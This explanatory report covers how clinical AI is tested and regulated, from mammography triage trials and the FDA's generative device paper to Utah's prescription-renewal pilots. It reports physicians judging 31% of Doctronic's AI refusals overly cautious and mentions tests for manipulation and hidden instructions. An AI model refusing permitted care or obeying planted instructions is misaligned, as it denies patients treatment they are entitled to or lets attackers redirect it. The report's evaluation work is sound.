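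The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 6.3 per 1,000 and 4.8% for standard reading. About seven more women were recalled for each additional cancer found, which is close to the ratio already accepted in screening.

Leaving low-risk mammograms unread can only miss cancers, so the trial's gain in detection must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. A programme that kept a human reader for the low-risk group as well might find more cancers. The Swedish trial that ecancer reports, with over 100,000 women, did this by sending low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. This saves less work than leaving the low-risk mammograms unread.

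In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first CE certificate for an AI that clears mammograms on its own. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara's main published study, of 463,094 women in Germany, did not test the AI working alone. Radiologists still read the mammograms and chose when to use the AI. The trial closest to what Vara is now allowed to do was in Córdoba, and it used a competitor's software.

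No screening programme has to use the product. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline under which, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists independently read every woman's images. Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices like this one.

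### Small polyps

Gastroenterologists set numerical conditions for a similar shortcut before AI could attempt it. During a colonoscopy, the doctor usually removes any polyps, small growths on the bowel wall, and sends them to a pathologist. Some are adenomas, which can become cancer, but many of the smallest are harmless. If the doctor could identify the adenomas from the camera image, a method called optical diagnosis, the pathologist's check would be unnecessary.

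In 2011 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published two thresholds for polyps of 5 millimetres or less. Both apply only to diagnoses that the doctor makes with high confidence, just as an AI's confidence threshold limits it to the cases it is surest about.

- To leave a harmless-looking polyp in place in the rectum or the adjoining sigmoid colon, the method must have a negative predictive value of at least 90% for adenomas.
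- To remove a polyp and discard it without sending it to the laboratory, the method must lead to the same date for the patient's next colonoscopy at least 90% of the time.

The first threshold allows one adenoma in every ten polyps left behind, because polyps this small rarely contain cancer and a later colonoscopy can find one that has grown. The same error rate would be far too high if the missed polyps were cancers.

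The first threshold is also easier to meet where adenomas are less common. A method with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a negative predictive value of just over 90% where 30% of small polyps are adenomas, so it passes. Where half are adenomas, the value falls to 80% and the method fails. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy avoided this problem in 2022 by setting its standards in terms of sensitivity and specificity. It asks for 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity if the doctor leaves a polyp in place, and 80% for both if the doctor removes and discards it.

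The evidence doesn't clearly justify giving current AI either permission. In *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, Zivic, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2026) find strong evidence that AI helps doctors notice polyps, but insufficient evidence to support discarding polyps based on the AI's diagnosis. Researchers have nonetheless begun to compare autonomous and AI-assisted diagnosis in a randomised trial.

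### Harder cases and unseen misses

Critics of selective autonomy worry that the people who read the remaining cases will get only difficult ones. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists could become fatigued and lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like because they so rarely see one. Trainees would also have fewer normal X-rays to learn from.

The mix of cases left for clinicians does get harder, as it did at the Bangladeshi eye clinic, but how much harder depends on the threshold and on how common the disease is. In the Córdoba trial, cancer was detected in about 0.8% of all examinations and still only about 2% of those that radiologists read. In the Danish hospitals, the abnormal share would rise only from 72% to 78%. The worry is much more serious for a system like the Indian one, which would leave radiologists with almost nothing but abnormal X-rays.

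Accuracy did not fall in Córdoba either, since radiologists found more cancers in the remaining third than standard reading found in all the examinations. But the AI's help could have hidden some loss of skill, and the trial was probably too short for such a loss to develop. Removing 64% of the readings is also likely to save less than 64% of a radiologist's time, because the easiest cases are probably the quickest to read.

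The other worry is that nobody will notice the AI's misses. Researchers can count them in a trial that reads every case both ways. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies in Córdoba together found 252 cancers, 11 of which the AI had cleared as low-risk. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,800 women whose mammograms the AI strategy left unread. A retrospective Norwegian study suggests a similar rate. Its strategy would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to Yao and Chae's *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).

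Human readers also miss cancers without anyone noticing. In Córdoba, standard double reading missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, while the AI strategy missed 24 that standard reading found, including the 11. Without the trial, nobody would have known about the 54 at the time of screening.

Still, routine use removes the comparison that exposed the 11. Vara says its monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. That should catch a sudden failure, such as a new mammography machine whose images the AI misreads, but it is much less likely to catch a slow increase in misses. At the Córdoba rates, a site that screens 10,000 women a year would find about 73 cancers, though chance alone could move that number from roughly 56 to 90. The AI would wrongly clear three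 or four cancers, and doubling that number would hardly change the detection rate.

Programmes therefore need to look for misses directly, by tracing women whose cancer appears between screenings or by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared cases. The sample has to be large because misses are so rare. Programmes also need separate results for each type of equipment. Nine of the 11 cancers the AI cleared in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary mammography but showed no increase with tomosynthesis. On these figures, the case for leaving low-risk examinations unread is much stronger for ordinary mammography than for tomosynthesis.

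## Examining AI as doctors are examined

Retinal and mammogram software gives one of a few fixed answers, so researchers can collect several hundred cases, establish the correct answer for each and count the errors. This method suits generative AI poorly, because a generative model produces free-text answers to whatever a patient or doctor types. In a discussion paper on generative devices published on 18 August 2026, the FDA said that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for makers to test a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

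Although retinal photographs vary endlessly, 819 patients were enough to measure IDx-DR's accuracy fairly well, so the number of possible inputs isn't an obstacle by itself. But a random sample of an AI assistant's conversations would measure the wrong thing. The assistant might deal with a rash, a drug dose and a chest pain in one afternoon, and a regulator would learn little about its performance on any of them from an average score over all three. If one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two, far too few to measure how often the AI recognises emergencies. Many questions also have no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge each response.

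Even a good measurement of a device's performance may become outdated. A generative device can respond differently to similar prompts, and it can change after release when its maker updates the model, the instructions given to it or the sources it searches, as the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains.

### The case for a licence

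Medical boards face a similar problem, since no exam could cover every patient a doctor will meet. They test a selection of knowledge and skills and rely on years of supervised practice for the rest. Several recent papers propose something similar for clinical AI. The FDA cites Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025), according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The FDA's summary of two such papers, quoted by Eglovitch, describes generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. Both papers propose regulation modelled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

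*How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) pointed out that the FDA generally requires companies to prove a device safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes. A general model might serve hundreds of purposes, and nobody could afford a trial like IDx-DR's for each. A trial also tests only one version of the software, so a model that changes every few months needs regular re-examination. Language models are still too opaque to certify by inspecting how they work, so examiners have to judge them by their behaviour, as they judge doctors.

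In some ways an AI is easier to examine than a doctor. Examiners can give it thousands of cases overnight, or the same case a hundred times, and the results apply to every copy of that version.

The analogy with medical exams is weakest in what a pass implies, because the same score supports a narrower conclusion about an AI than about a doctor. A medical graduate who knows which antibiotics interact with blood thinners will almost certainly also notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. These abilities tend to occur together in people, and supervisors have watched the graduate for years. An AI can be excellent at identifying drug interactions but unreliable at noticing that a patient is in distress. Examiners therefore have to test an AI for abilities that medical boards take for granted in doctors.

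### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA has not adopted a licensing system. According to the agency's page, its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Public responses to the paper's 26 questions were due by 19 October 2026. Makers of generative devices still have to use the existing routes to market.

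The first idea in the paper is a grid for ranking devices by risk, so that the FDA can ask for more evidence where the risk is greater. One axis describes what the software does. At the low end it only gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Further along it directs action, for instance by urging a patient to seek emergency care. Then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts with full autonomy. The other axis describes how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

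In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone whether their chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust their long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives advice. Among autonomous systems, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

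The FDA would look at what an answer leads people to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to take. Sending everybody to hospital also counts as a failure. Hall Render lists the harms that concern the FDA, including unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust.

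The strep prescriber's position on the grid depends heavily on how its maker describes it. The word "confirmed" means a laboratory or rapid test has already found the bacteria, so the AI mainly has to choose a treatment. Without a confirmed result, the AI would also have to decide which sore throats are bacterial, and it would make more mistakes. If a clinician signed off each prescription, the same software would move from full autonomy to supervised action.

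Its position on the other axis is less clear. Most wrong prescriptions for strep would do little lasting harm, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. But penicillin can kill a severely allergic patient. The FDA's ranking seems to give more weight to the usual error than to the worst one, which is reasonable only if the device reliably asks about allergies.

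### Ten things to test

The FDA's proposed examination has two parts. The first is benchmarking, which means running the device through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. Digital Health Insights compares it to a board exam. Examiners would test the finished device, including its instructions and safeguards, rather than only the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the maker builds the device). Two devices built on the same model would therefore each have to pass.

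Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements in four groups, depending on the device's purpose and risk. This table's third column follows Innolitics' summary of what the FDA wants to examine, and the last column adds an example test for the strep prescriber.

| Group | Element | What examiners would probe | Possible test for the strep prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, too many or too few alarms | Late in the conversation, a patient mentions being unable to open their mouth fully, a possible sign of an abscess |
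| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, drift in long conversations, needless refusals | A parent asks for a second course for a brother whom nobody has tested |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information, deferral | A patient keeps testing positive and may carry the bacteria harmlessly while a virus causes the symptoms |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, patients who need different treatment | A patient is allergic to penicillin |
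| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | The patient mentions the allergy only if asked |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversion, implausible values | A parent gives a four-year-old's weight as 40, which is plausible in pounds but not in kilograms |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, over-reliance by users | A patient with limited reading skills has to understand when to seek help |
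| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, order of the facts | The same facts arrive in 50 different orders |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels | Speakers of several dialects describe the same symptoms |
| Agentic | Acting in several steps | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | The pharmacy's system returns an error after the AI has sent the prescription |

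An AI might write a different prescription when the patient lists the same facts in a different order. Medical boards don't check doctors for this, so an AI's consistency needs its own test. The FDA also counts needless refusals as failures, so a device can't do well on safety by deferring every patient.

The last element is hard to reconcile with full autonomy. The strep prescriber might not need a human checkpoint, because a pharmacist can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it. But nobody can take back a clot-dissolving drug once it has been injected, so if the FDA applied the element strictly, a person would still have to approve the most dangerous steps of an otherwise autonomous system.

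Makers would set the scoring rules and pass marks before testing, but the FDA says little about how to derive them. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that pass marks should follow from the requirements a company writes when it designs a device, and that the agency does not discuss how to write such requirements for software with such varied outputs. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come before the others. The answer affects how much a pass would mean. If the strep prescriber could offset missed emergencies with good empathy scores, it might pass while being dangerous, so each safety element would need its own pass mark.

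### From old records to real patients

Test cases don't include missing records, hurried staff or patients who answer a different question from the one they were asked. Clinical confirmation, the second part of the FDA's examination, is meant to find the problems these cause. Innolitics lists five forms of it, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure.

The maker can start by running the device on past patients' records, adding some invented cases where real ones are scarce. For the strep prescriber, this would expose wrong doses and ignored allergies. It would reveal much less about how well the device questions patients, because an old record contains only what the original clinician asked and wrote down.

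Shadow deployment adds the problems of a working clinic, such as a late swab result or a misspelt drug name, without letting the AI's outputs affect the patient's care. It is better suited to software that reads scans than to software that interviews people. The strep-prescribing AI has to interview patients, so those in a shadow trial would probably have to go through the interview twice.

Medical schools already use trained actors to examine students, and the FDA suggests testing AI the same way. Actors can present rare dangers more often than real patients do. For example, one in three could play a patient with a penicillin allergy who mentions it only if asked, which would quickly show whether the AI asks. But actors can present only the problems that the scriptwriters anticipated, and the test can't measure how often the AI would fail with an ordinary mix of patients.

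The next form again uses real cases, and clinicians judge how the device handled them, with or without blinding. The most rigorous form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, which follows patients from the start. Such a study could show whether people given antibiotics by the AI take them correctly and return if they get worse.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. IDx-DR had to pass one to answer a single question about the retina. A device that prescribes for strep has to obtain and interpret much more varied information, yet it might reach patients after a less demanding test because the FDA ranks its errors as less serious. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Lenz finds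 the five methods reasonable and notes that other kinds of device have been evaluated with them before. Lenz thinks the hard part will be deciding how many cases each study needs, and the FDA has also asked for advice on this.

### Who marks the exam

Paying people to grade written answers costs money. The FDA would expect graders to work from rubrics, which are scoring instructions based on clinical guidelines or checked by experts. Graders would also have to be independent of the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. Where no single answer is right, they might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

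An AI could act as a grader under the same independence rule. Innolitics has lobbied for this since 2024 and would benefit from it commercially. For example, it suggests having people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, then using their grades to train a model that grades the rest. Under its earlier proposal to the FDA, engineers and radiologists would audit the AI grader, which would need an acceptance rate above 95%.

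An overall rate like this has the same weakness as the agreement rates in Utah, and a random audit doesn't fix it. If 100 of the 10,000 reports contained a dangerous error, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of those 100, too few to measure what share the grader catches. The people checking an AI grader should therefore plant extra dangerous answers among the ones it marks.

Using a grader from a different company than the device's may not be enough either. Both companies' models may have learned the same outdated dose from the same web pages, and the grader would then mark the device's mistake as correct. Human experts share misconceptions too, but a written rubric that states the current dose protects against this error whether the grader is a person or a model.

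### Tests that leak or become too easy

A public benchmark may already be in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it means the score partly reflects memory. Innolitics reports that the FDA names it as one of three problems with public benchmarks. Device makers may be unable to rule out contamination, because they often know little about how another company trained the model. Examiners can check for it by changing the names and numbers in the questions and seeing whether the score falls, although a model might still recognise the underlying case.

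The second problem is saturation, when nearly every system scores close to the maximum. If one strep prescriber gets 990 questions out of 1,000 right and another gets 995, the gap could easily be due to chance or to a few badly written questions. The scores also don't measure whether the remaining errors would hurt anybody. The third problem is that the questions may not represent real use. For example, an exam question usually states the patient's allergy, which a real patient may forget to mention.

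Innolitics welcomes the FDA's interest in shared benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across devices. That would be an improvement on the retinal devices, whose pass marks have changed from trial to trial. But a shared exam also gives every developer a reason to train for it, so the questions would have to stay secret. An independent body could hold the questions and run the tests, though the trade association AdvaMed has objected to using outside laboratories to oversee generative products. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), AdvaMed argues that these laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand a product well enough to evaluate it properly.

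Keeping the test questions secret matters even more for retesting. The FDA suggests testing a device again on the same capabilities after its model or instructions change. If the maker knows which questions the device failed last time, the maker can correct those answers without making the device better at similar cases. Examiners would need new questions of the same difficulty for each round.

The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each model. The file could describe where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail in medical use and how the developer will announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in an application without seeing its contents. The file would help reviewers look for contamination, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A file would not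 authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

### UpDoc

The FDA has already cleared a device that includes a language model. UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025 for a narrow function that clinicians supervise. Innolitics describes the device as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that it holds a conversation but follows fixed rules, which always give the same output for the same input. In a device of this type, the language model might interpret "one-sixty, maybe a bit over" as a blood pressure reading, and the rules would then determine what to do at 160.

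This design avoids much of the testing problem. Engineers can check the rules as they would check ordinary software, because the rules accept a limited set of inputs. The model could still misunderstand the patient or garble the instruction when passing it back. The clearance did not allow a language model to invent its own treatment plan or practise as an autonomous doctor, and it does not extend to other products that use the same model.

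Sources disagree about whether such a device counts as generative AI. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way", and Mesko also found none when reviewing the FDA's list. MedTech Dive and Mesko may have left UpDoc out because fixed rules govern its medical decisions, or because they didn't know about it.

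A company could build the strep prescriber in the same way, since guidelines for confirmed strep are specific enough to write as rules. The exam could then mainly test whether the model asks the right questions and records the answers correctly. Much of medicine is harder to write as rules, and the FDA's broader examination matters most for devices in which the model itself makes the clinical judgement.

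### Replies to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, made one of the more detailed objections. Its letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but opposes "broad claims of generalized 'competency'". The Chamber wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device will perform, such as gathering information, identifying suitable treatments and recognising when to call for help.

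Most of those tasks already appear among the FDA's ten elements, and the FDA would choose elements according to the device's intended use, so the two sides are closer than the Chamber's language suggests. The wording still matters, because certifying a device as "competent in primary care", rather than for treating confirmed strep in adults, would invite patients to trust it with problems that nobody had tested. But separate proof for every task brings back the expense that made licensing attractive. A reasonable compromise would be to let a maker reuse general results, such as those for consistency, and require new evidence on the dangers specific to each new task.

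The Chamber is more persuasive about the grid. It argues that the FDA gives makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on either axis, as the strep example illustrates. If a slight change in wording led to much heavier requirements, companies would design their products around the boundary. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers points for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The FDA worries that patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and this concern applies much more strongly to the second tool.

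The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the existing low-, moderate- and high-risk device classes, or which generative products count as devices at all. A company with an AI that prescribes for strep could place it on the grid and still not know whether testing with actors would be enough or it needed a trial.

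Lenz points out that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are essentially new names for verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs). The new names could cause confusion when a company adds a generative feature to an existing device and has to document both. Lenz thinks the proposed premarket tests fit within current FDA processes, but that the proposed monitoring after release may need new legal powers.

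Other legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the FDA regulates products, while state boards license the people who practise medicine. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself arguably falls under both, and FDA clearance alone would not make it a licensed prescriber under state law.

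A licence also lets a board discipline a doctor, but an AI has no career to lose. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

Formal policy may be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It was accepting plans for pre-agreed software changes as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The first few clearances of generative devices could likewise set the standard before the FDA issues formal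 guidance.

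## Independence earned under supervision

Some regulators and companies want AI to go through supervised practice, as new doctors do. At first, physicians approve every decision it makes about real patients. They check less of its work once they agree with it often enough.

This approach suits tasks such as prescription renewal, which have no reference standard like the reading centre's grades in the IDx-DR trial. The reviewing physicians' judgement has to be the standard instead, and requiring their approval protects patients while evidence accumulates. Utah was the first American state to try this approach with prescriptions.

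### How Utah suspends its rules

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules of this kind through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company and one product, for up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The head of the agency that enforces the rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. In return, the state receives monthly data to help it decide whether to change the rule permanently.

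The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits when the state can take enforcement action. Despite the title, all parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the Division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. The Division also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

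That promise is hard to reconcile with the Office's FAQ, which describes the named physician as the accountable practitioner behind every order. Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves their legal remedies. But a physician whose name is on thousands of AI renewals faces less risk from the licensing authority than one who renews prescriptions personally.

A state can waive only its own rules. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and that some experts think Doctronic's system falls into that category. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

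### Three agreements compared

The Office has also approved August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which provides physical therapy exercises. The agreements with Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health differ considerably in how strictly they define success.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs, mostly for chronic conditions | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | Starts treatment for mild to moderate acne |
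| Physicians approve beforehand | First 250 patients (now the first 250 prescriptions in each medication group) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians approving each prescription |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every side effect or handover |
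| Agreement rate required | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injections, new prescriptions, changes of dose | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions, changes of dose | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, drugs taken by mouth |

Legion's terms are the clearest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Over the next 1,000, Legion can have at most nine. The stricter requirement makes sense because by then a bad renewal can reach the patient before a physician reads it.

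Doctronic's agreement sets no numerical targets for the measures it lists, which include the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, patient satisfaction, and the time a renewal takes. An AI that immediately approved every request would do very well on approvals and speed. Doctronic must report how often the AI agrees with physicians separately for approved and refused requests, which is more useful than Legion's single rate. But without targets, the Office has to judge whether the results are good enough, and companies and critics can't tell in advance what would count as failure.

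Nolla has the lowest numerical requirement even though its AI makes the most difficult decision. The AI examines a five-angle face scan and a questionnaire, decides how severe the acne is and chooses a treatment. The lower figure is defensible because the treatments are creams and gels, and doctors may reasonably prefer different ones. ABC News reports that Nolla also needs zero serious adverse events and written state approval to advance, and that its first review stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight. The state also requires the AI to catch every "hard stop", a case that fixed rules should have blocked, such as a pregnant patient.

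Nolla's use of two physicians could make 95% agreement harder to reach, depending on whether one physician's objection counts as a disagreement. If each physician independently agreed with 97% of the prescriptions, both would agree with only about 94%.

Nolla says it did most of its testing before launch. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". Fadul would like to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary infections and influenza.

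### Ending an agreement

Either the Office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. Once either gives notice, the Division can again treat AI renewals as unlicensed practice. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement becomes void if the Office finds the plan inadequate. No error rate or number of injuries triggers this automatically.

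Nolla and Expect Fitness face firmer rules. According to the Office's FAQ, they must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns the system to full physician review. This is a better design for an emergency because nobody has to decide whether one serious injury justifies a pause.

Detecting gradual problems depends on what the companies report. In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state's audits rely on the reporting required by each agreement. The Office says it verifies the key figures and that outside auditors examine the decision logs of the newer treatment pilots.

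### What Doctronic's AI does

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with records in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts has a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illness, overdue laboratory tests and anything else the patient takes. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a physician.

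Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Doctronic's application for the pilot cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The cases were urgent-care video visits, not prescription renewals, so the figure doesn't measure how well the AI recognises when a patient should stop an existing medication.

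In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Different diagnoses can lead to the same advice, as with a cold and a mild sinus infection, but the large gap between agreement on diagnoses and agreement on plans also suggests that the researchers were somewhat generous in counting plans as matching. Experts who reviewed the cases with differing diagnoses judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

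### The first five months

Doctronic did less well on actual renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures the state published in May 2026 for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They also agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and called the other 31% overly cautious.

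Physicians initially agreed with about 85 of every 100 decisions, including about 66 of the 72 approvals and 19 of the 28 refusals. At that rate, they would disagree with about 38 of 250 decisions, while Legion is allowed four disagreements.

A second physician reviewed the approvals the first had questioned and agreed with the AI on about two-thirds of them. Counting these as agreement raises the agreement rate for approvals from 91% to 97%. This procedure can only raise the rate, because nobody sought a second opinion on the approvals the first physician had accepted. If physicians disagree with one another this often, a second reader would probably have questioned some of those too.

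The remaining 3% of approvals are more worrying, because neither physician thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify renewal. Without prior review, about two in every 100 patients who used the service would have received such a renewal. Many might not have been harmed, since a physician can want another question answered without thinking the drug is dangerous.

These reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the AI advances. They also worked from information the AI had collected, so they could easily overlook a symptom it had not asked about. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should help most if the evaluators also question some of the patients.

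The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, interprets the results favourably, saying that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and that the system generally erred towards caution. If that comparison is right, physicians might also fail the 98% test that Legion has to pass. Legion's shorter list of drugs may make agreement easier, but the state could be asking for more consistency than doctors achieve, and high agreement would not necessarily mean good decisions.

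The system's caution also meant that about nine in every 100 requests went to a physician when the reviewer thought the AI could have approved them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The AI would then approve more borderline cases, and the agreement rate measured before the change would no longer be a reliable guide to its performance.

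### Still in Phase One

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When its physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

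This record is reassuring for an AI whose work physicians check, but it is much weaker evidence about what the AI would do alone, because the physicians could stop its worst renewals. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit, since it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as 24-hour service and support for several languages.

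Doctronic was still in Phase One in July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that physicians reviewed every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026. According to the Office's FAQ, any continuation requires a decision by the Office.

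The Office has made it harder to leave Phase One. Under the original terms, 250 patients would have been enough for the whole drug list. The Office now requires 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medications. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's list, of which there are at least nine, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move every group out of Phase One.

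This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets and blood pressure drugs would show very little about blood thinners. But the approach may leave rarely requested drugs under full review indefinitely. Even within one group, how much 250 cases can prove depends on how rare the dangerous errors are.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state on the regulation of doctors, but its members learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

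The Board's medical argument was that each renewal gives a clinician the chance to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or new interaction, and ask whether the drug still works. It warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. Its members also thought that people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal before it takes effect, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

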